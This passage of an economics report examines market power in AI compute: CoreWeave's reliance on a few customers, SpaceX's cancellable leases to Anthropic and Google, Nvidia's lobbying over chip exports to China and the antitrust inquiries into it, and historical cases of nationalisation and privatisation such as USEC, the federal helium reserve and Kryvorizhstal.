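| 2023 | 35% | 21% |
| 2024 | 62% | 15% |
| 2025 | 67% | under 10% |
| January to March 2026 | 45% | 20% |

Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer from 2023 to 2025. CoreWeave has since spread its risk further by signing more AI developers and ordinary businesses, but most of its revenue in early 2026 still came from two companies, which it did not name in its 2026 filing.

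Other providers have grown through similarly large contracts. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based AI cloud, had revenue of about $118 million in 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion through 2031. Oracle's current revenue comes from many customers because of its software business, but its future revenue looks much more concentrated. Oracle reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue that month, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from it over about five years. If Oracle's total included the whole agreement, OpenAI accounted for about two-thirds of it.

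CoreWeave raised its prices in 2026, even though having so few customers might seem to put it in a poor position to do so. The company said in August that its near-term capacity was effectively sold out and that several customers wanted each chip it brought online, according to CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It had raised prices by about 25% in July. IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports a further 10% increase later in the quarter, for a total of about 37%.

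Customers are also helping to pay for construction. CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. According to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026), Intrator said that waiting buyers would take all of the company's capacity immediately but that it was holding some back. A provider that feared its main customer would not hold back capacity it could sell.

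CoreWeave nevertheless made little profit from its strong position. Its operating income in the third quarter was $207 million, or 6% of revenue, and interest cost it $846 million. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on share prices falling, calculated that annual revenue per megawatt had dropped to $9.2 million despite the higher prices. Long contracts explain part of this. They protect the provider if rents fall, but they also mean that price increases reach only new or renewed business. CoreWeave expects the contracts it signed in the second quarter to have margins 5 to 10 percentage points higher than others from recent quarters.

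Debt weakens a provider's position if demand falls, because a company with large payments due can't leave chips idle for long while it waits for a better offer. CoreWeave owes about $47 billion, and in November investors demanded a yield of about 15% to hold its 2030 bonds. If a customer that provided a fifth of its third-quarter revenue had stopped paying, CoreWeave would have lost $732 million, nearly as much as its interest bill.

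A take-or-pay contract also protects a provider only if the provider delivers what it promised. CoreWeave must meet delivery and service conditions to earn its contracted revenue. In early November, Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft had tightened its oversight of some projects at Nebius and two other AI clouds, IREN and Nscale, while concentrating on its own data centres. A missed deadline could give Microsoft the chance to renegotiate, though closer oversight doesn't mean that it wants to cancel.

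### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, rents computing power to customers on very different terms. Anthropic leases the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029. If both leases run their full length, SpaceX will collect about $74.5 billion, according to Live Trading News' *SpaceX*.

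Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have obtained a bulk discount. Musk said in September that Colossus 1 held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. At 730 hours a month, Anthropic pays about $7.45 an hour for each chip. At market rents from October and November 2026, the same mix would average about $4.45, using the B200's rent for the GB200's. Anthropic therefore pays roughly two-thirds more per chip than small customers do, though it gets an entire site on one network, which few other providers could offer. Google pays about $11.46 an hour per chip, slightly more than the $10.85 at which the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, rented in late November.

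The headline totals greatly overstate the firm commitments. *The Motley Fool* reported that either side can end Google's lease with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Live Trading News describes SpaceX's leases in general as cancellable on those terms from 2027. SpaceX's quarterly report, filed in August, is consistent with this. It put the non-cancellable value of the company's computing contracts at $14.1 billion at the end of June, about 19% of the full value of Anthropic's and Google's leases.

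Under such a clause, a lease of almost three years works more like a renewing three-month contract. If market rents halved, Google could save about $460 million a month by moving, so SpaceX would probably have to cut its price. If rents doubled, SpaceX could threaten to end the lease and find another tenant. The 90-day right helps whichever side has better alternatives at the time, which in 2026 was SpaceX.

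Joskow's findings help explain why SpaceX could accept this. A supplier needs less protection when its investment has other uses, and SpaceX develops its own AI models. It reportedly intends to keep about 60% of its first 10 gigawatts for itself and Musk's other companies. It also had $100.8 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so it had less need than CoreWeave for long contracts to persuade lenders to finance it.

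SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. At that speed, the company could recover its money before a glut gave tenants more bargaining power. His estimate is based on current rents, though, and SpaceX's AI business lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter after deducting $1.89 billion of depreciation and amortisation.

Short commitments earn much more in a shortage. Anthropic's lease brings in about $50 million a year for each megawatt, more than five times the figure Chanos calculated for CoreWeave. The companies may count megawatts differently, and some of CoreWeave's sites may have opened too recently to earn a full quarter's rent. But the difference is large enough to suggest that CoreWeave's customers have kept much of the benefit of rising rents by signing early.

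The evidence from 2026 fits the prediction for a shortage. Very large customers paid market rents or more, and they put up cash in advance. There were some signs of a move towards balance in November, as contract rents for the newest chips fell and Microsoft became more demanding. Older chips would probably be the first to stand idle in a glut, but their rents were still rising in the third quarter, when CoreWeave reported increases of 30 to 50% for its Ampere and Hopper models.

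### Countervailing power against Nvidia

Hyperscalers are far bigger than most compute providers, so they might be expected to negotiate better terms with Nvidia. They accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the October 2026 quarter. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "countervailing power" for buyers' ability to offset a seller's power. He argued that a powerful seller gives its customers a reason to become powerful too. His examples included the retailer Sears, which bought tyres from Goodyear at 29 to 40% below the going price.

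Galbraith also recognised that countervailing power fails when demand exceeds supply, because the seller no longer needs any particular customer. Nvidia's results in 2026 support this, since its gross margin stayed near 75% despite the size of its customers. The memory makers did even better when selling to Nvidia.

The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales is also shrinking. Based on the growth rates Nvidia reported, their share was about 69% a year earlier. The hyperscalers can use their own chips in place of Nvidia's, but Nvidia can increasingly sell to other customers. Nvidia's financial support for neoclouds has therefore helped its bargaining position as well as its sales.

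Even if hyperscalers won lower prices, their customers might not benefit. Suppose a memory shortage limits output to 10 accelerators, and a hyperscaler bargains the price down from $40,000 to $30,000 each. Nvidia loses $100,000 and the hyperscaler gains it, but rental prices stay the same because the number of accelerators hasn't changed. Customers gain only if the lower price leads to more computing and the hyperscalers compete to rent it out.

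George Stigler made a similar objection to Galbraith in 1954, asking why two powerful firms would pass their gains on to consumers instead of splitting them between themselves. Customers can even lose when a buyer gets a lower price by purchasing less, as in the monopsony example, because that leaves less computing for everyone else to rent.

A large customer can also strengthen the seller's position without intending to. CoreWeave says in its annual report for 2025 that it uses only Nvidia GPUs in its data centres because of its obligations to customers. While those obligations last, CoreWeave can't respond to an Nvidia price increase by buying from AMD.

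## Rent-seeking and government

Nvidia's profits give it a good reason to pay for political protection, and they give governments a good reason to demand a share.

### What firms will spend to win a rent

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that the usual measure of a monopoly's cost leaves out most of the waste. In the earlier example, a lone chip seller earned $40,000 on two chips, and a third customer, who would have paid $5,000 more than a chip cost to make, went without. The usual measure counts only that $5,000 and excludes the $40,000, because that money passes from buyers to the seller. Tullock compared such transfers to theft, which leads thieves to buy tools and householders to buy locks. Firms will likewise spend up to $40,000 to win or keep the monopoly.

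Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974, in a study of government controls in India and Turkey. Import licences for scarce goods were valuable, so firms competed for them. If officials awarded licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build factories they didn't need. Krueger valued the rents from Indian controls at 7.3% of national income in 1964, and those from Turkish import licences at about 15% of national output in 1968. In 1975, Richard Posner assumed that firms competing for a monopoly spend all of its expected profit trying to win it. On that assumption, the chip monopoly would waste $45,000, nine times the usual measure.

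Tullock published a simple model of this competition in 1980. Each rival's chance of winning a prize V equals its share of total spending. A rival that spends x while the others spend y expects to gain:

V × x / (x + y) − x

A firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If n equal firms compete, y is (n − 1)x, so each spends (n − 1)V/n² and together they spend (n − 1)V/n. The table shows the result for a prize of $100 million.

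| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

At its October 2026 rate, Nvidia earns about $310 billion a year in operating profit. If a government chose each year who would receive that profit, two equal rivals would spend a combined $155 billion competing for it, and ten would spend a combined $279 billion.

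Nobody spends close to this much on chip politics. Nvidia's best-known political payment is a $25 million donation towards a new White House ballroom, and the company now earns that much in about 42 minutes. Economists call this mismatch between stakes and spending the Tullock paradox. Nvidia's spending is low largely because most of the rent comes from the shortage and from products that customers want, rather than from governments, so only the part that a political decision could change is worth lobbying over. Money may also do little to sway officials who have other reasons for their decisions.

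Rivals spend less when their stakes are unequal. In the earlier auction, where entry would cost the monopolist 65 and bring the rival 35, the monopolist always wins. In Tullock's contest, the monopolist would spend about 15 against the rival's 8 and win 65% of the time. The monopolist therefore has the advantage in politics too, though it wins less reliably than in an auction.

### Protection and extraction

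George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline to start since Congress created it in 1938. Akimitsu cites Luigi Zingales's broader 2017 argument that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to gain political power, which then helps it keep its market power.

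In 1987, Fred McChesney argued that officials can start the exchange themselves by threatening a firm with a costly rule and accepting payment for dropping it. In one of his examples, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to regulate used-car sales, and the FTC wrote a rule that required dealers to disclose defects. The dealers lobbied hard and donated to politicians, and in 1982 Congress vetoed the rule it had asked for, so the dealers' spending only got them back to where they started.

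The theories differ on what a firm gets for its money. If Stigler is right about Nvidia, its political spending should produce rules that hurt its rivals. If McChesney is right, Nvidia should mostly be paying to recover business it had before the government intervened.

### Lobbying over chip exports to China

Nvidia's largest political campaign has been for permission to sell better chips to China. Jensen Huang argues that exports keep foreign customers dependent on American technology and help pay for research, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). His opponents in Congress fear that the chips will strengthen China's military.

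The campaign appears to have succeeded, at least in formal policy. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would drop a planned rule requiring licences for data-centre chips worldwide. In August it began licensing the H20, which it had restricted in April. In December President Donald Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s by November 2026.

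Congress has been less receptive. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill on chip exports (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, and would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The administration's rules already prohibited those exports.

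These results fit McChesney's theory better than Stigler's. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The licences gave back part of what the government had taken away. They gave Nvidia no advantage over AMD, whose MI325X chip is subject to the same tariff as the H200.

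It is also hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved. Huang told lawmakers that Trump saw the H200 sales as an opportunity for the United States. The administration was negotiating over trade at the time, and China had just used its control of rare earths to pressure American manufacturers.

The ballroom donation has drawn the most suspicion. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had told lawmakers that the administration asked for the money, according to News' *Nvidia CEO faces 11 hours of closed-door questioning by lawmakers* (2026). The H200 decision came just over a month after the donation. Huang denied any connection, and Minval Politika notes that the published material contains no evidence that the donation was a condition of the approval.

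US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. An Nvidia executive reportedly pressed US officials to halt an investigation into the two companies' relationship, according to Business Standard's *Why Nvidia dominates AI, and what Huang's scandal could cost the firm*. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

Lobbying for permission to export isn't a clear case of rent-seeking, because a firm that wins permission may produce more. In a shortage, though, an H200 chip made for China uses memory that could go into an accelerator for someone else. The US licensing rule tries to deal with this by requiring applicants to show that their exports won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

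The export rules have also produced waste of the kind Krueger described. Nvidia's engineers designed several weaker versions of its chips just to stay below successive US limits. In 2025 the company took a $4.5 billion charge on one of these, the H20, an amount 180 times the ballroom donation.

### The government's share of China sales

The US government asked for a share of the revenue in return for the licences. It wanted 15% for the H20. Huang told lawmakers that Trump asked for 50% for the H200, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%.

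A payment set as a share of revenue takes a larger share of profit. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a 25% payment takes a third of the gross profit, and a 50% payment would take two-thirds. If the only alternative was no sale, Nvidia could have paid up to 75% and still covered the cost of making the chip. Nvidia's real limit was lower because it could use the same memory in products for other customers.

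The H20 payment never had a clear legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Colette Kress said in August 2025 that the government had published no regulation requiring the 15% payment, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia warned investors that a request for such a payment could lead to litigation. According to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026), Meeks said the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, considered the arrangement unlawful.

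For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but the export licence requires an inspection in the United States before the chip goes to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff when it enters the country. Jacobs explains in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that the tariff relies on a 1962 national security law and exempts chips for American data centres. According to The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks called the tariff a workaround, adopted after Teter had warned Nvidia that it could not lawfully hand over its profits.

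Neither arrangement raised much money in its first months, because Nvidia sold so few of the chips.

| Chip | Share requested | Sales to China | Most the share could have raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 15% | About $50 million, August to October 2025 | $7.5 million |
| H200 | 25% | None by late April 2026, then under $890 million in the July quarter | About $220 million |

The H20 row is based on Nvidia's earnings call for the October 2025 quarter. No public record shows that Nvidia paid the 15%, and in its filing for the quarter to April 2026 it still described the payment as something officials expected. The H200 limit is based on Nvidia's statement that shipments of all its Hopper chips to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July 2026 quarter. Customs should have collected the tariff on any H200s in those shipments. Even $220 million would have been less than 0.4%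 of Nvidia's operating profit that quarter.

China's government limited sales more than the 25% charge did. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly delayed or refused H200 shipments. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China then let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s case by case. Each company's US licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

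Tariff payments may have risen since then. In November EconoTimes reported an estimate that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If that is right, shipments must have grown enormously after July. The tariff applies when chips enter the United States, so it would already be due on these. At an assumed $20,000 a chip, it would come to $3 billion.

The two governments resemble Cournot's separate owners of copper and zinc, because Nvidia needs both to agree before it can sell in China. Washington wants a share of the revenue, while Beijing wants its own companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia says Chinese officials have discouraged customers from buying its data-centre products and encouraged them to buy locally. Stigler's theory therefore fits China well, but the firms protected there are Huawei and other domestic designers.

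Meeting one government demand has not protected Nvidia from the next. The share the government requested rose from 15% to 25% in four months. Huang said Nvidia would also pay 25% on Blackwell chips if the government allowed their sale. Trump has said he has thought about taking a government stake in the company.

### Antitrust inquiries

American antitrust law doesn't prohibit having a monopoly or earning a 75% margin. To win a monopolization case, the Justice Department would have to show that Nvidia gained or kept its power by excluding competitors rather than by selling better products.

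An antitrust inquiry into Nvidia became public in 2024. Competitors alleged that Nvidia threatened to penalize customers who bought from other suppliers and to charge them more for networking equipment, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia faces antitrust probe over AI GPU dominance*. Nvidia denied this and said customers could choose whichever products suited them.

By October 2026 the inquiry covered much more of Nvidia's business, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV. Officials had asked whether Nvidia offered more accelerators to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They had also looked at its purchases of Run:ai, which helps data centres use their chips efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers.

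The department most recently asked whether the $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an essential distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to harm rivals. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips. The department has taken no action, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, but Reuters found no indication that he is involved in the inquiry.

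The European Commission has taken less public action. It cleared the Run:ai purchase without conditions in December 2024. Reuters reported the same month that the Commission was also asking other companies whether Nvidia tied sales of its products together. Those questions do not appear to have led to a formal case.

French investigators searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. They were concerned about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia said the French competition authority was asking whether gaming and data-centre GPUs belong in separate product categories. Separate categories would probably make Nvidia's position in data centres look stronger, because many other companies' graphics chips do not compete there, although Google's TPUs do. Defining the market is an early step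 in a competition case, so a final decision may be a long way off.

When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The US government later required Nvidia to sell China weaker chips or none. In September 2025, China's regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the Mellanox terms by complying with those rules. Two months later, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, but Nvidia still listed the finding as a risk in its filing for the April 2026 quarter. China can use the case as leverage in trade talks even if it never imposes a penalty, much as officials in McChesney's account profit from threats they don't carry out.

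Antitrust law can reach foreign companies, as when American prosecutors won guilty pleas from Samsung and Hynix for fixing DRAM prices. Akimitsu therefore goes too far in arguing that it cannot reach the most concentrated steps of the supply chain because the companies are abroad or in state hands. However, price-fixing is a crime, and ASML breaks no law by being the only company that can make an EUV machine.

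### Whether any authority has changed Nvidia's share or conduct

Export controls have changed Nvidia's market share far more than antitrust has. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, but less than 1% in the July 2026 quarter. The controls were meant to limit China's access to computing, and they have left Nvidia's lead elsewhere intact.

Antitrust enforcement had its clearest success before the AI boom. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm for $40 billion. The deal would have given Nvidia influence over the designs that many of its competitors, including Amazon and Google, use in their own processors. The FTC sued to stop the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

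No authority is publicly known to have forced Nvidia to change its prices, bundling or allocation of accelerators. The inquiries may still have made it more cautious. For example, it has promised to keep SchedMD's software open, and it licensed Groq's technology and hired its staff instead of buying the whole company, a structure that often avoids a full merger review. Nvidia might have made these choices without the inquiries, and the Justice Department is examining the Groq deal anyway.

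The inquiries have moved much more slowly than Nvidia's products. The table counts Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin as separate generations.

| Inquiry | Public since | New generations since then | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | September 2023 | 3 | Questions about market definition, spring 2026 |
| US Justice Department | Mid-2024 | 3 | Questions to companies, October 2026 |
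| China | December 2024 | 2 | Preliminary finding, September 2025 |

Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* describes the American inquiry as three years old, which would mean it began before it became public.

A contested case can take far longer. AMD first complained to the European Commission about Intel in 2000, and the EU's highest court did not confirm the annulment of Intel's 2009 fine until 2024. Even a five-year case would be slow in the market for AI compute. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the chips in use at the start of the case would make up at most 0.4% of the stock at the end.

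A slow case could still matter if it targeted practices that continue from one chip generation to the next. A ban on tying the supply of accelerators to purchases of networking equipment would apply to Feynman chips in 2028 as much as to Blackwell. The ban would help rivals most once they had chips to spare, because a customer who is free to buy from AMD still has to wait if AMD has none.

Merger reviews move faster because the companies want to complete their deal. Nvidia expects to close the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so the Justice Department has only months to decide whether to try to block it. The department could still challenge the deal after it closes, but separating two companies that have combined their staff and software is much harder than blocking the purchase.

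## Public control and re-privatisation

A government that wants more than a share of a company's profits can take over the company, but that doesn't always end private control permanently. Bolivia has nationalised its oil and gas industry three times since 1937, and after the first two takeovers it let private companies back in. Research on such reversals mostly covers oil, mines and utilities in developing countries. No published study seems to apply it to AI compute, so any lesson for chips is an inference.

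### How an investor loses its leverage

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between foreign investors and host governments. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a mining company can go elsewhere before it builds, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the company can't move it and local people learn how to operate it, so the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. A data centre that depends on one customer faces the same hold-up problem.

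Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $200 million a year before tax. If a company needs $120 million a year to justify building the mine, it will accept a tax of up to $80 million a year. After the mine opens, the company can't recover the $1 billion, so it would keep operating even if the tax rose to $190 million a year.

Some investors use alliances to limit their losses from nationalisation. Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and received almost full compensation. Anaconda had no Chilean allies and received nothing, according to Eden and colleagues.

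Changing technology also protects investors. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that, unlike mining companies, these firms did not steadily lose leverage. Where technology kept changing, foreign firms lost leverage very slowly, and some could gain it.

The owner of an AI data centre can't move the building, but the chips inside last only a few years. A government that seized one would soon need new accelerators from Nvidia or one of its rivals, whereas seizing a copper mine also brings decades of ore.

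Vernon's theory does not easily explain why nationalisation declined. According to Thomas Andersson, practically all countries stopped seizing foreign companies over about five years from the mid-1970s, although, under the theory, host governments should have been growing stronger. Even at the peak, between 1960 and 1976, governments in developing countries seized fewer than 5% of foreign-owned firms.

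### Oil prices and nationalisation

The price of oil explains some of the timing. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Their VoxEU summary of an earlier version counts 73 up to 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalisations almost disappeared when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned as prices rose.

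In a study that controlled for permanent differences between countries, governments were more likely to nationalise when oil was expensive compared with its long-term trend and when their political institutions were weak.

This is puzzling, because private oil companies tend to be more efficient, so a government should earn more in the long run by taxing them. Suppose seizing an oilfield would cost the government $200 million a year in lost efficiency. At an interest rate of 10%, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing $2 billion today. If a price spike allows the government to seize $3 billion of extra profit this year, it gains by nationalising.

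A tax that rises with the oil price could collect much of the windfall and still leave the company a reason to invest. But no outside court can force a government to keep such an agreement. It lasts only while the government values future revenue more than immediate gain, or while other institutions restrain the government.

The memory shortage has produced a similar windfall for chip companies. On this theory, governments should face the most pressure to take a share of it while the shortage lasts. But the main companies are based in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, where courts and legislatures can restrain a government, so the theory implies that taxes are more likely than seizure.

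### Why countries go back and forth

*The Privatization-Nationalization Cycle* (Chua, 1995) attributes the popularity of nationalisation to nationalism rather than high prices. It traces repeated shifts between private and state ownership in Latin America and Southeast Asia. In Mexico, where a revolution began in 1910, foreigners owned three-quarters of the mines by 1911, while less than 3% of the farming population owned any land. The government nationalised major industries in the 1930s, privatised in the 1940s and 1950s, nationalised again, and was privatising once more when Chua wrote.

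In Chua's account, free markets make foreign investors or an ethnic minority rich. Leaders then win support from the poorer majority by promising to take back the country's wealth. Public ownership leads to losses and drives investors away, so a later government sells the nationalised assets. Chua accepts that economic failure helps explain the sales, but she argues that it can't explain why countries nationalise again when nationalisation has failed before.

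Chua notes that the United States has had no comparable cycle, so her theory doesn't predict that the country will nationalise Nvidia. People in rich countries can still resent a few very visible winners. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (July 2026), Schneier and Sanders argued for taxing AI computation and developing AI under public control.

A country could go through the same cycle without ethnic conflict or a foolish government. Chang, Hevia and Loayza (2010), in *Privatization and Nationalization Cycles*, modelled a government that wants only to maximise its citizens' welfare. In the model, private owners pay productive workers more, so people work harder but incomes are unequal. A state owner can't commit to doing the same, because once the work is done it would rather equalise pay. Workers expect this and make little effort.

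When the price of the resource is low, the country needs the higher output that private owners provide. When the price is high, the country can accept some inefficiency, and sharing the income equally matters more. Switching is costly, so the government keeps the current system when the price is in between. The table gives results from simulations based on oil prices, in 2008 dollars per barrel.

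| Version of the model | Privatise below | Nationalise above | Average public period | Average private period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | $36.70 | $60.40 | 22 years | 14 years |
| Nationalising costs a third more | $36.20 | $67.80 | 24 years | 18 years |
| Smaller productivity gap between workers | $25.70 | $51.70 | 53 years | 13 years |

Chang and colleagues chose the model's settings to resemble Bolivia's history, so the 22 and 14 years are not predictions. The differences between the rows are more useful. Making nationalisation more expensive lengthens both public and private ownership, because a government is less willing to sell an asset that it can't easily take back. In the last row, the most productive workers produce five times as much as the least productive, rather than ten times, so the country loses less when people stop making an effort. Chip design relies heavily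 on talented engineers, so by this logic a state should give up a chip-design firm sooner than an oilfield.

Taxes on private profits also make nationalisation less attractive in the model, because the public already receives more of the income. Bolivia relied largely on fixed royalties. When gas prices rose between 1995 and 2005, the government's share of the value fell, and it nationalised the industry in 2006.

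### The American uranium monopoly

The United States has sold some strategic businesses it created, although it has had no broad cycle of nationalisation. From the 1940s the federal government ran the country's uranium enrichment plants, which made fuel for reactors and material for nuclear weapons. Congress moved the business into a government-owned corporation called USEC, and the government sold it on the stock market in July 1998. USEC then had about 75% of the North American market and 40% of the world market, according to Government Executive's *Treasury completes sale of uranium agency* (1998).

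The sale raised about $1.9 billion. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, says this was $800 million more than expected and attributes the difference to a rule that put the Treasury in charge. The Government Executive article gives a total of $2.4 billion, which appears to include about $500 million of borrowing twice. USEC described the $1.9 billion as 100 million shares plus $550 million of debt, which fits a share price of about $14.

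USEC's managers influenced who would run it. Groups led by Lockheed Martin and General Atomics had tried to buy the company, each with its own management team. According to The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* (1999), the board let USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, hear the rivals' confidential presentations and then criticise their bids. Lockheed had offered $1.9 billion, the same amount the share sale raised. According to Nuclear Engineering International, USEC said neither group had made an acceptable bid.

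Timbers kept his job, and his base salary rose from $325,000 to $600,000. He also received a $617,625 bonus and shares worth about $900,000. The managers' plan relied on a new laser technology that the outside bidders doubted would work. USEC abandoned the technology 11 months after the sale.

By January 2001 USEC's shares had fallen to $4.37, according to Government Executive (2001). The company kept using 60-year-old technology, and its last plant consumed as much electricity as the city of Memphis. Demand for enriched uranium fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011. USEC stopped enriching uranium in May 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014).

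Private investors owned USEC, but taxpayers still bore much of the risk that enrichment would stop. The Energy Department said it needed uranium enriched with American technology for its weapons programme, and USEC was the only supplier. The department provided about $280 million for USEC's centrifuge project from 2012, then put a national laboratory in charge of the project in April 2014. The department and USEC made 23 deals between the sale and July 2015, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2015).

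### The federal helium reserve

The US government began its helium programme in 1925 to secure supplies for defence and stored the gas underground near Amarillo, Texas. A 2013 law ordered the Bureau of Land Management to sell the whole system, which still supplied 20% of American demand and 9% of world demand shortly before the auction, according to gasworld's *How the federal helium system asset sale could change the market*.

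The government opened sealed bids on 25 January 2024, and the German gas company Messer won both lots. It offered $353 million for the gas field, the pipeline and 800 million cubic feet of helium. It bid $21 million for another billion cubic feet of helium and later raised this to $70 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Interior Closes on Federal Helium System Sale to Gas Supplier* (2024). That brought the total to $423 million. The Treasury eventually received $460 million, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Helium System sale provides $460 million to U.S. Treasury* (2024).

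Messer had two advantages over an outside bidder. It had operated the system under contract since April 2022, and it belonged to the partnership that owned the plant for enriching the reserve's crude helium. The government's sale did not include this plant, and the trade magazine E&P reported that any other buyer would have had to negotiate with the partnership or build a new one. Three days before the auction, Messer (2024) argued publicly that technical expertise should take priority over privatisation. The concern about supply was reasonable, but the argument also favoured Messer, which was already running the system.

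These advantages could reduce the price without anyone breaking a rule. A bidder that expects little competition has no reason to offer much, and Messer's first bid for the billion cubic feet was less than a third of what it finally agreed to pay.

Helium became scarce less than two years after the sale. Chipmakers use it to control the temperature of silicon wafers while etching circuits. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 trapped about a third of the world's supply in the Persian Gulf, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material following 60 Minutes report*. Short-term prices more than doubled, and the American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect no more than half its usual deliveries, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*.

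The Energy Department designated helium a critical material that autumn, which makes more federal finance available to producers. La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors* notes that earlier government lists of critical minerals had omitted helium because domestic supply seemed secure. Keeping the reserve would not have prevented the shortage, since it supplied only 9% of world demand, but it would have let the government decide which American users received the reserve's helium first.

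### Kryvorizhstal and the effect of an open auction

Ukraine sold 93% of Kryvorizhstal, its largest steelworks, in June 2004 for about $800 million. The buyers were Rinat Akhmetov, the country's richest businessman, and Viktor Pinchuk, the president's son-in-law. The tender required bidders to have produced large amounts of coke, a steelmaking fuel, in Ukraine, which ruled out foreign steelmakers. A group that included US Steel and Lakshmi Mittal's LNM had offered about $1.5 billion.

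The Orange Revolution brought a new president to power in early 2005. Ukrainian courts cancelled the sale, and the government took back the steelworks and refunded the buyers. That October the government held a new auction on live television, open to foreign companies, with a starting price of about $2 billion. Mittal Steel outbid two rivals and paid $4.8 billion, six times the 2004 price. Mittal's company still owned the steelworks twenty years later.

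Excluding foreign bidders cost Ukraine at least $700 million in 2004, the gap between the winning bid and the highest known offer. The price Mittal's company paid a year later is harder to explain, at $4.8 billion against its group's earlier offer of $1.5 billion. Competition from other bidders probably accounts for some of the increase, and expectations about the steel market may also have changed.

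An example shows why insiders care so much about the rules of a sale. Suppose a local business group values a steelworks at $3 billion, and two foreign companies value it at $4 billion and $5 billion. In an open auction, the price rises to just over $4 billion, where the second-highest bidder drops out, and the local group gains nothing. If the rules exclude foreigners, the local group can win at a minimum price of $0.8 billion and gain $2.2 billion. The group could spend almost that much on rent-seeking to get the exclusion and still come out ahead.

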